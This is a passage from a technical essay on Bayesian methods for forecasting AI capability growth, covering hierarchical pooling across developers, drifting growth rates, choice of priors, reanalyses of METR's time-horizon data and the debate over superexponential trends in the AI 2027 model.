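Here t_j is the time a skilled human needs for task j, κ is the rate at which difficulty rises with the logarithm of that time, and u_j is the task's extra difficulty compared with others of the same length. *BRIDGE* (2026) supports the straight-line relation. It estimates difficulty from AI results with a statistical model and finds that difficulty rises linearly with log human time. It also forecasts that the 50% horizon will double about every six months. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests that the line is only an approximation. A forecaster can replace it with a flexible curve.

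The 50% horizon h_i is the task length at which average difficulty equals the AI model's ability:

log h_i = (θ_i − α) / κ

Above the tasks come the abilities, which scatter around a trend in release date x_i:

θ_i = f(x_i) + v_i, with v_i ~ Normal(0, ω²)

If f is a straight line with slope g, the horizon doubles every κ ln 2 / g years.

The top level lets growth differ by developer. For an AI model from developer d,

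θ_i = m_d + g_d x_i + v_i, with g_d ~ Normal(γ, φ²)

Here m_d is the developer's starting level, γ is the average growth rate across developers, and φ measures how much their rates differ. *AI Cartography* (2026) has a comparable top level, which splits the variation in latent ability into a part explained by characteristics such as model size, a part specific to each contributor, and a remainder.

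A forecaster who has only ECI scores can start at the level of abilities and treat each published score as a noisy measurement of θ_i. *Measurement Error and Meta-Analysis*, from the guide to the Bayesian fitting program Stan, describes this approach, which treats the true values as missing data. Meta-analysts combine the results of separate medical trials in the same way. As before, the forecaster should use whole posterior draws of the index.

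### Partial pooling with two models and with eight

Suppose that a separate line through developer d's scores has slope ĝ_d with standard error s_d. If γ and φ are known and the errors are normal, the hierarchical estimate of the developer's growth rate is

w_d ĝ_d + (1 − w_d) γ, where w_d = φ² / (φ² + s_d²)

The weight w_d is close to 1 when the developer's own slope is precise and close to 0 when it is noisy. The standard deviation of the pooled estimate is s_d √w_d, which is always smaller than s_d.

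For example, let growth rates average 15 ECI points a year with a standard deviation of 3 between developers, and let scores scatter by 2 points around each developer's line. One developer has released eight models at three-month intervals, and another has released two models six months apart. Both sets of scores rise at 25 points a year (own calculations):

| | Eight models | Two models |
|---|---|---|
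| Standard error of the developer's own slope | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Weight on its own slope | 86% | 22% |
| Pooled growth rate | 23.6 | 17.2 |
| Standard deviation after pooling | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The same observed growth leads to different forecasts because two models could easily show a rise of 25 points a year by chance. Pooling reduces the average error across developers but can make the estimate for one of them worse. If the developer with two models has found a faster method, pooling will hold down its estimate until the developer releases more models.

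METR fits success curves with a common slope for all AI models, which is an extreme case of pooling. It settled on this after finding that predictions kept improving as it pulled each model's slope closer to the average. That result gives no reason to assume that all developers improve at the same rate.

### Priors for the spread between developers

The example took φ as known, but the pooled growth rate of the developer with two models depends heavily on it. The rate would be 15.3 points a year with φ = 1 and 22.6 with φ = 10 (own calculations).

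A forecaster can't estimate φ precisely from a handful of developers. Even if the forecaster knew the growth rates of three developers exactly, the 95% confidence interval for φ would run from 0.5 to 6.3 times the sample standard deviation of those rates. With five developers it would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times, and with ten from 0.7 to 1.8 times (own calculations).

Andrew Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006), the usual reference on this problem, advises against an inverse-gamma prior with very small parameters. This prior was once a common default, but the result depends on those parameters whenever φ could be near zero. Gelman finds that a uniform prior on φ works reasonably well with many groups but tends to overestimate φ with fewer than about five. For few groups, he recommends priors such as the half-Cauchy, the positive half of a bell-shaped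 curve with heavy tails, with a scale chosen from outside knowledge.

The shape of the likelihood explains the problem with the uniform prior. For large φ and D developers, the likelihood falls only in proportion to 1/φ^(D−1). With two developers the area under that curve is infinite, so a uniform prior doesn't produce a valid posterior at all. With three it does, but the posterior has a very long tail. Take three developers with estimated growth rates of 12, 15 and 18 points a year, each with a standard error of 2 (own calculations):

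| Prior on φ | Posterior median of φ | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.0 | 58 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 5 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | 2.7 | 7 |

A spread of 58 points a year is about twice the growth rate of Anthropic's scores since October 2025, so the uniform prior gives weight to implausibly large values. The other two priors give similar medians and differ mainly in the tail, which matters most for a new developer with no record of its own.

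Using a single best estimate of φ is also risky. With few developers, that estimate is often zero, and the formula then gives every developer the same growth rate and leaves out the uncertainty about whether they differ. A Bayesian fit avoids this by averaging over all plausible values of φ.

### What more developers can't add

Partial pooling treats developers' growth rates as separate draws from one distribution. That is a poor description of a new training method that spreads through the whole industry. Suppose that such a method changes developer d's growth rate by c + u_d, where c is common to all developers and u_d is particular to one. The average change over D developers then has variance

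φ_c² + φ_u² / D

where φ_c and φ_u are the standard deviations of the two parts. Adding developers shrinks only the second term. If φ_c is 5 points a year and φ_u is 3, the standard deviation is 5.8 with one developer, 5.2 with five and 5.0 with twenty (own calculations).

Reasoning models may be a case of this kind. If reasoning training caused the speed-ups at both OpenAI and Anthropic, they are two measurements of a single change in method, so a forecaster can learn little from them about how often such changes occur or how large the next one will be.

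Shared tests create the same difficulty. A revision of METR's task suite can shift the measured growth of every developer at once, and a hierarchical model without a term shared across developers would treat the shift as agreement between separate sources. Costa argues that an evidence record should let users see which results changed after a benchmark revision and which conclusions depend on one programme. A forecaster can check both before treating developers as independent.

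The common part also affects forecasts of the frontier, the highest score among all developers. The forecaster simulates every developer's next model and keeps the best score in each simulation. If five equally strong developers have independent forecast errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score is on average 3.5 points above the shared central estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is only 2.5 points above (own calculations). Treating developers as independent when their errors are correlated therefore makes the central forecast too high and misstates its uncertainty.

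The remedy is to let the common growth rate γ change over time and to keep φ for lasting differences between developers.

### A growth rate that drifts

The simplest way to let growth change is a local linear trend. For successive generations k,

S_k = S_(k−1) + g_k + ε_k

g_k = g_(k−1) + η_k

S_k is the frontier score and g_k is the current growth per generation. The term ε_k, with standard deviation σ_ε, is a one-off jump in the level that leaves later growth unchanged. The term η_k, with standard deviation σ_η, changes the growth rate, so it affects every later gain. If σ_η is zero, growth is constant apart from the jumps. A version in calendar time multiplies g_k and the two variances by the time between generations, and a third equation can add measurement error.

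The equations show how uncertainty grows with distance. Adding up h future gains after generation n gives

S_(n+h) = S_n + h g_n + (ε_(n+1) + … + ε_(n+h)) + (h η_(n+1) + (h−1) η_(n+2) + … + η_(n+h))

The first future change in the growth rate enters all h gains, while the last enters only one. Since 1² + 2² + … + h² = h(h+1)(2h+1)/6, the forecast variance is

h²P + hσ_ε² + σ_η² h(h+1)(2h+1)/6

where P is the variance of the estimate of the current growth rate, and S_n counts as exactly known. The contribution from jumps grows in proportion to h, the contribution from the uncertain current rate in proportion to h², and the contribution from drift approximately in proportion to h³. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the drift term by about eight.

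Unfortunately, a short record contains very little information about σ_η. The 16 ECI gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, counting one model per release date, show this. The table fixes the ratio of σ_η to σ_ε at four values, finds the best fit for each, and calculates the standard deviation of the forecast in ECI points (own calculations):

| Drift σ_η | Jumps σ_ε | Likelihood relative to no drift | One generation ahead | Five ahead | Ten ahead |
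|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.87 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.78 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 |

All four fit the data almost equally well, and the choice among them hardly affects the forecast for the next generation. Ten generations ahead, roughly two years at the record's average pace, the standard deviation is three times as large in the last row as in the first. The forecaster's prior on σ_η determines most of that difference.

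Single gains vary by almost 2 points, so a change of 0.3 in the average gain is hard to see until it has accumulated over many generations. The main evidence for drift is that the two largest gains, to the first o1 models and to o1 itself, were consecutive. They could be a temporary surge in the growth rate or two separate jumps, and 16 gains are too few to tell which.

The local linear trend also becomes unrealistic over long distances. With σ_η = 1, there is about a one in five chance that the growth rate will be negative ten generations ahead (own calculation), though a record score can't fall. One solution is to pull the growth rate back towards a long-run average:

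g_k = γ + r(g_(k−1) − γ) + η_k, with r between 0 and 1

The variance of the growth rate then levels off at σ_η²/(1 − r²). But the forecaster has to supply a value for r, and the data constrain r no better than they constrain σ_η.

### Moss's reanalysis of METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, is a worked example of the lower levels of this model. Moss fitted the equations for attempts, tasks and abilities together, without a developer level or a drifting growth rate. Instead, he chose four shapes for the trend f and compared the results.

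He found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI models. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task about 4.7 times as long. Assuming a linear trend in ability, he estimated that the 50% horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which is close to METR's own estimate.

Of the four trends, the curve that levels off almost never reaches even a horizon of one month. The other three give these average dates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

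| Horizon and trend | 50% success | 80%, typical task | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Feb 2029 (Jul 2028 – Oct 2029) | Oct 2030 (Dec 2029 – Oct 2031) |
| One month, quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Feb 2028 (May 2027 – Feb 2029) | Jan 2029 (Dec 2027 – Aug 2030) |
| One month, power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Apr 2028 (Aug 2027 – Jun 2029) | Jun 2029 (May 2028 – Feb 2031) |
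| 125 years, straight line | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) | Dec 2032 (Oct 2031 – Mar 2034) | Aug 2034 (Apr 2033 – Feb 2036) |
| 125 years, quadratic | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2030 (Aug 2028 – Jul 2032) | Dec 2030 (Feb 2029 – Dec 2033) |
| 125 years, power law | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) | Sep 2030 (Feb 2029 – Jun 2033) | Sep 2031 (Sep 2029 – Mar 2035) |

At 50% success, the straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month horizon 10 months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. The month here appears to mean about 730 clock hours, not the 167 working hours used earlier. With a 4.3-month doubling time, a horizon of 167 hours in September 2028 would put the trend below one hour in December 2025, when METR's estimates for the best models were several hours (own calculation).

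The four trends have nearly equal predictive scores, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because each AI model has its own deviation v_i from the trend. If the fit leaves out one of a model's task results, the model's other results still determine its ability, whichever trend the forecaster has chosen. A score of this kind therefore mostly tests the equations for attempts and tasks. To compare trends, a forecaster would have to leave out whole AI models, preferably the latest ones.

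Moss warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. He also let AI coding tools choose the priors and didn't test how sensitive the results were to them, expecting the choice not to matter much given the amount of data. That expectation is reasonable for ability and difficulty, which are estimated from thousands of attempts, but less so for the parameters of the trend, which depend on a small number of AI models. When he tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date, the posterior for that date was barely different from its prior.

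### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss's other main claim was that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. That claim depends on which tasks the 80% refers to. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which its average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%. At 50% the two horizons agree, because easy tasks raise the average as much as hard ones lower it. At 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because easy tasks can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while hard ones can lower it by much more.

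For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's original paper gave about 15 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice and that METR computes something close to the typical one. His typical horizon is about 26 times his marginal one, a gap of 4.7 doublings, or 20 months at his doubling time (own calculation). This matches the delay in the straight-line rows of the table. Moss summarized the effect on timelines as no more than about a year, which is roughly right for the quadratic but too low for the straight line.

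Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits one curve to the results of all tasks, so the curve averages over easy and hard tasks of any given length. Kwa compared three figures for the latest AI model in Moss's chart, which he took to be Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon was about 110 minutes by Moss's typical definition, 42 minutes according to METR, and about 5 minutes by Moss's marginal definition. Kwa expected a better treatment of noisy human times to raise METR's figure, so the correct marginal value should lie between 42 and 110 minutes.

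Alexander Barry, a stationician who works with METR, had built a separate Bayesian version of the time-horizon model. He agreed with Moss that the marginal definition is the right one, but his 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were about a tenth of METR's. He suggested that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both kinds of time, only about 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured time. Moss used a single spread τ for all tasks, so errors in the estimates made tasks of equal length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do. Barry treated tasks with estimated times separately from those with measured times, and defined the horizon on the measured ones.

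Moss accepted that he had been wrong to say METR computes the typical horizon. He didn't accept that it computes the marginal one, because METR never averages explicitly over differences between tasks. He thought METR's figure matched neither definition. He also added GPT-5.2 and plots of the typical and marginal curves to his analysis.

The exchange leaves little support for the claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long. The spread in difficulty that Moss reports also seems too small to support it. If difficulties are normally distributed and all tasks discriminate equally well, a standard deviation equal to a factor of 4.7 in length would make the marginal 80% horizon about half the typical one, not one twenty-sixth (own calculation). The rest of the gap between the two horizons would have to come from large differences in discrimination or from a problem in the calculation.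 Barry's higher estimates fit Kwa's argument, though Barry hadn't yet published his model when he commented. METR wrote in its March note that it hadn't explored Bayesian models thoroughly enough to present them, but thought they were unlikely to move estimates outside its published intervals.

Both sides agreed that the human times need their own level in the model:

log(recorded time) = log(true time) + error

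METR's note puts the standard deviation of this error, in natural logarithms, at 0.78/√n for a task with n successful human attempts and 1.05 for a task with only an estimate. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later added a level for this error to Moss's model. Korenblit found that the Weibull distribution Moss had suggested for the times fitted worst. Its predictive score was −1219.3 (higher is better), compared with −1164.9 for the log-normal and −1097.5 for a Student-t distribution, which allows for occasional very slow or very fast people.

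Korenblit also fitted a trend with one bend, which Moss had skipped because of the computing time. The slope rises from 0.41 to 3.14 at a bend in early 2024. A procedure that weights statistical models by how well their combined predictions match left-out results gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. Korenblit calls this a lean toward the bent line rather than a clear win, because the two fit almost equally well. His analysis has not been formally reviewed, and the nearly eightfold increase in slope suggests that the part before the bend depends on very few AI models. However, the date of the bend agrees with the April 2024 break that Epoch AI found in the ECI.

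### Latent-state models proposed in 2026

A model with a bend assumes that the trend changes slope once, at a date the forecaster has to find. A latent-state model instead assumes that the process moves between hidden states, such as ordinary and fast progress, with a fixed probability of switching at each step. Several 2026 papers use this idea to monitor AI systems, but none tests it on a series of capability scores from successive model generations.

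Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues come closest to real test data. They used Claude and OpenAI models on four datasets, which they arranged into sessions of consecutive tasks. Within each subject area, success rates for different kinds of task share a mean μ and a concentration ν, and a larger ν pulls them more strongly towards the mean. With s successes in n attempts at one kind of task in one hidden state, the pooled success rate is

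(s + μν) / (n + ν)

With μ = 0.7 and ν = 10, two successes in two attempts give an estimated success rate of 75%, and eight in eight give 83% (own calculation). The study suggests that ignoring the dependence between consecutive tasks can make reliability estimates overconfident. It chose the number of hidden states by how well each version predicted held-out data, which is feasible with long sequences of tasks but hardly feasible with 16 model generations.

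Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, tested a filter with four hidden states on real data, but the data were daily share prices from 2021 to 2025. A language model reads market evidence and gives each state a probability q(s), and the filter combines these with its previous beliefs:

new belief in state s ∝ q(s)^η × belief predicted from the previous step

An exponent η below 1 reduces the influence of an overconfident language model. Dixon set the states and the chances of switching between them in advance. A forecaster of AI progress would have to do the same, because there are not enough past switches to estimate them from. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a companion paper, warns that an agent with perfect forecasting and decision rules can still perform poorly if its belief about the hidden state is inaccurate.

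Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical model for estimating the risk of an AI system in use. It separates a fast-changing hidden state for the system's current interactions from slow-changing ones for risks in its data, hardware and algorithms. They support it with theorems and an illustrative example. One theorem gives an upper bound on the expected delay before the model's filter detects a lasting shift, but it assumes the filter is given the new drift as soon as the change happens. Someone watching for a change in AI progress has to estimate that drift from the first few models after the change.

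They also prove that the influence of the starting beliefs fades geometrically if each step brings different beliefs closer together. A drifting growth rate doesn't meet this condition on its own. If two forecasters start with different growth rates, the equation g_k = g_(k−1) + η_k preserves the difference, and only new scores can reduce it. The theorem also covers only beliefs about the hidden state, so it doesn't guarantee that two forecasters with different priors on σ_η will ever agree.

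## Choosing priors and showing their effect

A short record barely constrains some quantities, such as how the growth rate drifts over time, so a long-range forecast depends heavily on their priors. Forecasters therefore need to justify each prior and show readers how much a different one would change the forecast.

### Where a prior can come from

The most obvious source for a prior is the earlier trend in the same measure. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that growth in 2023–2025 matched the longer trend to within 11%. A narrow prior around seven months would therefore have looked well supported at the time. METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days, which means growth about 60% faster (own calculation). The new tasks explain part of that difference, but the example shows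 that a trend can quickly stop being a good guide.

Using an earlier trend as a prior also makes it easy to count data twice. The seven-month figure already includes models from 2024 and early 2025, so a forecaster who takes it as a prior and then updates on every model since 2024 counts some models twice. If the prior and the data came from the same observations, the update would shrink the standard deviation by 29%, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new (own calculation).

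Growth in computing power is another source of priors. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argues in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that doubling the horizon should take about twice as much training compute, because feedback on a task twice as long arrives half as often. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in horizons. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) warns that limits on chip production, investment and energy could slow the growth in compute.

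The conversion from compute to capability is the weak point. The AI Futures Model sets the compute needed for its milestones by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Anyone who takes a prior from that model and then updates it on those horizons counts the same data twice, even though the prior appears to be about compute.

Spending is an even less direct measure of capability. The same group notes that leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight, but revenue trends change often and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything).

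For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, there is no trend to extend, so Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, starts from the human brain. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take a total amount of computation somewhere between what the field has already used, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over the exponents. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers 3 of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the approach. Lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ would raise the 20% to 30% (own calculation). Erdil also thinks that developers could make up for worse algorithms with more compute, which would raise the probability.

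Forecasters can take a rate from other technologies when AI has no record of its own. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) lists 11 ambitious research goals that scientists reached in a median time of 75 years. Such a list leaves out projects that failed, and the forecaster has to judge which technologies resemble AI. Davidson calls his arguments of this kind fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

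Expert judgement can draw on facts that trends leave out, but it depends on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Answers also changed when the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year instead of the year for a given probability. Experts have usually seen the same benchmark charts as the forecaster, so their opinions partly reflect data the forecaster already has.

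### Updating a growth rate

The partial-pooling formula also updates a normal prior for a growth rate, except that the forecaster chooses the prior's mean m and standard deviation s₀ instead of estimating them from other developers. If new scores give an estimate ĝ with standard error s, the posterior mean is w ĝ + (1 − w) m, where w = s₀² / (s₀² + s²), and the posterior standard deviation is s√w.

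The ECI gives an example in which the prior and the data don't overlap. Before the April 2024 break, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year, which serves as the prior mean. The seven records from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro then rose by 12.1 points a year, with a standard error of about 1.6. The results for three widths of prior are (own calculations):

| Prior standard deviation | Weight on the new scores | Posterior growth rate | 95% interval |
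|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year (weak) | 98% | 12.0 | 8.9 to 15.1 |
| 3 points a year (moderate) | 78% | 11.3 | 8.5 to 14.0 |
| 1 point a year (strong) | 28% | 9.4 | 7.7 to 11.0 |

The strong prior gives the narrowest interval only because the forecaster assumed at the start that growth was unlikely to have changed much. In the year to November 2026, the best score rose by about 21 points, well above all three intervals. A weak prior lets the forecast follow the latest scores, but it doesn't protect against another change in the process.

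New data can also become less informative as a test ages. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), horizons are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models approach the limit of its tasks. This increases s in the formula, so the prior has more influence on the forecast as the newest models arrive.

### Discounting data from before a break

A power prior uses old data but gives them less influence. The forecaster raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

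posterior ∝ initial prior × (likelihood of old data)^a × likelihood of new data

If the discount factor a is 0, the old data have no effect, and if it is 1, they count as much as the new data. With a = 0.25, four old observations carry as much information as one new one. For a growth rate with normal errors, discounting by a multiplies the standard error of the old estimate by 1/√a.

For the ECI, the slope before the break has a standard error of about 1.5 points a year. At a = 0.25, the power prior has a standard deviation of 3, which makes it identical to the moderate prior in the table and gives a growth rate of 11.3. The growth rate would be 10.1 if the old data were not discounted and 12.1 if they were left out (own calculations). The strong prior's standard deviation of 1 corresponds to a = 2.25, which gives the old scores more than double their full weight. If those scores are the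 only reason for the prior, this is too narrow, and the standard deviation should never be below 1.5.

The value of a is hard to choose. It represents how far growth after a change in training methods resembles growth before it, and one or two past changes are too few to estimate that. A forecaster can treat a as another unknown, but must then rescale the old likelihood so that it integrates to one for every value of a. Otherwise the result depends on arbitrary constants in the likelihood. Even with the rescaling, the prior on a largely determines the result, so it is simpler to report the forecast for several values of a.

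Discounting with a power prior also treats the old growth rate as merely imprecise, so it widens the prior without moving its mean. A forecaster who believes that the new training method made progress faster has a reason to raise the mean too.

### When the event has never happened

A record with no successes is an extreme case of a short record. Davidson asks what probability an observer should give to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. The observer knows how much effort has gone into AI research since 1956 and that this research hadn't produced AGI by 2020, but nothing about how close researchers have come.

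He treats research as a series of trials, such as calendar years, each with the same unknown chance q of success. The prior for q is a beta distribution, with density proportional to

q^(v − 1) × (1 − q)^(w − 1)

The numbers v and w act like successes and failures that the observer saw before the first real trial, so Davidson calls them virtual. The mean of this distribution is v / (v + w), which is the chance p that the first trial succeeds. Each failed trial multiplies the density by 1 − q. After n failures the distribution therefore has the same form with w + n in place of w, and its mean is v / (v + w + n). Davidson mostly uses one virtual success. Then 1 + w = 1/p, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is

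1 / (n + 1/p)

Multiplying the chances of failure over the next k trials gives the chance of at least one success:

k / (n + k − 1 + 1/p)

Setting p to one half gives Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for someone who knows nothing about q. After 64 failed years, it puts the chance of AGI in the next 16 years at 20%. But in 1956 it would have put the chance of success within ten years at 91%. That figure becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if it lasts a month, so a supposedly uninformative prior produces strong forecasts that depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Davidson avoids this by adjusting p to the trial length so that the chance of success over a fixed period matches a stated value.

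From several groups of past research projects and technologies, he estimates that p is between 1/1000 and 1/100 a year, with a central estimate of 1/300. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is then 4%, with a range of 1.5% to 9% (own calculations from the formula, which match his after rounding). Sixty-four failures reduce the central yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The record contains little information about such a rare event, so the prior determines nearly the whole answer.

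The number of virtual successes controls how fast the estimate falls. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts from a chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds that, for AGI, this choice matters much less than p.

One objection is that research has no well-defined trials. A year of work isn't an independent attempt with a constant chance of success, because researchers build on earlier results. Davidson replies that forecasters don't need to believe in the trials, because the formulas imply a distribution over the total effort needed to reach AGI, and forecasters can adopt that distribution directly and ask whether it is reasonable. He also compared his results with models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. Those models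 gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but their estimates were within a factor of two of his after a few decades.

That reply works for the independence assumption, though Davidson says the argument isn't conclusive and that he analysed only a few sequential models. It doesn't help choose the unit of effort. His central estimate for 2036 is 4% if trials are years, 8% if they are percentage increases in total researcher-years, and 15% if they are percentage increases in the compute used for the largest AI systems. Compute grows quickly, so the coming years contain many more compute trials than past years did. The framework also leaves out how capable AI systems have become, which is most forecasters' main evidence. It is best suited to events with no measure of progress.

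### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

The prior that most affects published AI forecasts is about the shape of the horizon trend. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, with a statistical model of when AI would match the best human programmers while working much faster and more cheaply. The model gave 45% weight to a superexponential trend, one that grows faster than any exponential. In that version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) than the one before.

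If effective compute grows steadily, the first doubling takes a time T, the next takes dT, the next d²T and so on. The time for n doublings is

T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, this total never exceeds T / (1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite after that much time. With the group's original values, T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, this takes 45 months. With d = 0.95, it would take 90 months (own calculations).

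The blogger titotal published a long critique of this model in June 2025. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* sets out the main objections:

- The group had given too much weight to superexponential growth, and many other curves fit past horizons equally well.
- The statistical model gave poor results when titotal ran it backwards to compare it with earlier data.
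- The date of the infinite horizon depends only on T and d. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would leave it unchanged.

The group accepted that many curves fit and that its reasoning was underdeveloped when it published. The poor backward results came largely from a bug in how the code interpolated the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. Fixing the bug alone pushed the median date back by nine months. The corrections, together with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one author's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability for the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

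The group answered that T has to change with the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI system with a much shorter horizon would also have a longer doubling time, so the whole curve should move later. This makes the curve consistent, but the date still depends on a value of d that comes mainly from judgement. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how hard different doublings would be without first working out what his answers implied for d. His comparison of hours with weeks implied 0.93, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 0.7. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after about 64 months if d were 0.93 throughout, or about 15 months if it were 0.7 (own calculations).

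The group defends superexponential growth with two conceptual arguments rather than past data. One argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if developers can build one with a finite amount of effective compute, the trend must become faster than exponential at some point. METR's original study made the same argument. The other is that very long tasks mostly require planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore take less new skill than doubling it from one minute to two. The group wrote that, on reflection, it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

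Hilton thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to current horizons. He expects faster-than-exponential growth eventually, once AI speeds up AI research, but argues that today's measurements contain almost no information about that. The newest models he considered all used reinforcement learning, which developers were scaling up from a low starting point. That scaling has to slow once reinforcement learning costs about as much as the rest of training. He also doubts that any skill makes tasks of arbitrary length equally easy. A project of ten million person-years seems harder to him than ten projects of a million each, because someone has to combine the results. He also questions infinite horizons, because every practical system has some chance of error. A system with 99% reliability on million-year tasks should be less reliable on tasks ten times as long.

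Lifland replied that he mostly agreed about the data and that they differed mainly in their intuitions about long tasks. The published percentages also refer to different claims: Hilton's 5% is for extending the bend in the measured trend, while the group's 45% is for a property of long tasks that would exist even if the trend so far had been straight. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, reads the acceleration since 2024 much as Hilton does. He attributes it to the growth of reinforcement learning, partly because other benchmarks also sped up, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

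The assumed shape of the trend can move a forecast by years. In the AI Futures Model, switching to a purely exponential trend while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings delays the forecast date of fully automated coding by five years, to 2034. One of the time-horizon study's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that changing d alone could move that date between 2028 and 2050.

### What data could settle

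Longer observation could eventually show whether doublings are getting shorter. Suppose that the horizon starts at 16 hours and the first doubling takes four months. After one year, an exponential trend would have produced 3.0 doublings, and a superexponential trend with d = 0.92, the group's later median, would have produced 3.3. Individual horizons have standard errors of about half a doubling, so this difference would be too small to detect. After two years, the trends would have produced 6.0 and 7.8 doublings. But a constant doubling time of 3.1 months would also produce 7.8 doublings in two years, and after one year it would differ from the superexponential trend by only 0.6 doublings (own calculations).

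By then the horizons would be between 1,000 and 3,700 working hours, far beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. To tell the two shapes apart clearly, testers would need tasks that take a person between six months and two years.

A clear upward bend wouldn't be enough to support the argument about long tasks, because it could also appear if AI had begun to speed up research or if developers were increasing compute faster. To separate these causes, a forecaster would need to plot horizons against effective compute instead of dates, but few models have public figures for both horizon and effective compute. The ECI can't replace that comparison, because the AI Futures Project expects it to grow linearly with the logarithm of effective compute even if horizons don't.

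Hilton's claim that the boost from reinforcement learning is temporary can be tested sooner. As of November 2026, ECI growth had not returned to the slower pace of earlier years. This is some evidence against a quick slowdown, but it fits a lasting shift to a faster exponential as well as it fits a superexponential trend.

Mathematics may provide a separate test. Hilton quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who estimated that the time a human mathematician needs for the hardest problems AI could solve had grown tenfold a year, from about five seconds for school problems to 100 minutes for Olympiad problems. On that trend, Brown didn't expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem before about 2028, and he says it happened much sooner. Hilton writes that a careful study confirming this acceleration would be substantial evidence against his own argument. The study would have to account for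 how much computing power each attempt used, and for developers announcing AI's successes more often than its failures. A commenter added that Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability shows no obvious superexponential trend, though Hilton doubts that the index would have to show one.

Whether an AI system better than people at everything would have an infinite time horizon depends on how the horizon is defined, so data can't settle it. The AI Futures Project requires the AI system to finish as fast as a human and within a matching compute budget. This gives it more time and compute on longer tasks, which could keep its success rate high. Lifland also imagines a test without ambiguous or broken tasks. On a real test, some tasks are impossible to complete reliably, so the measured horizon would stay finite however capable the system was.

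### Checking a prior

Before fitting the model, the forecaster first draws parameters from the prior, simulates histories and asks whether they are plausible. The weak prior in the ECI example fails this check. Its mean of 8.3 and standard deviation of 10 give a 20% chance of negative growth (own calculation), although a record score can't fall. A prior restricted to positive rates would avoid this.

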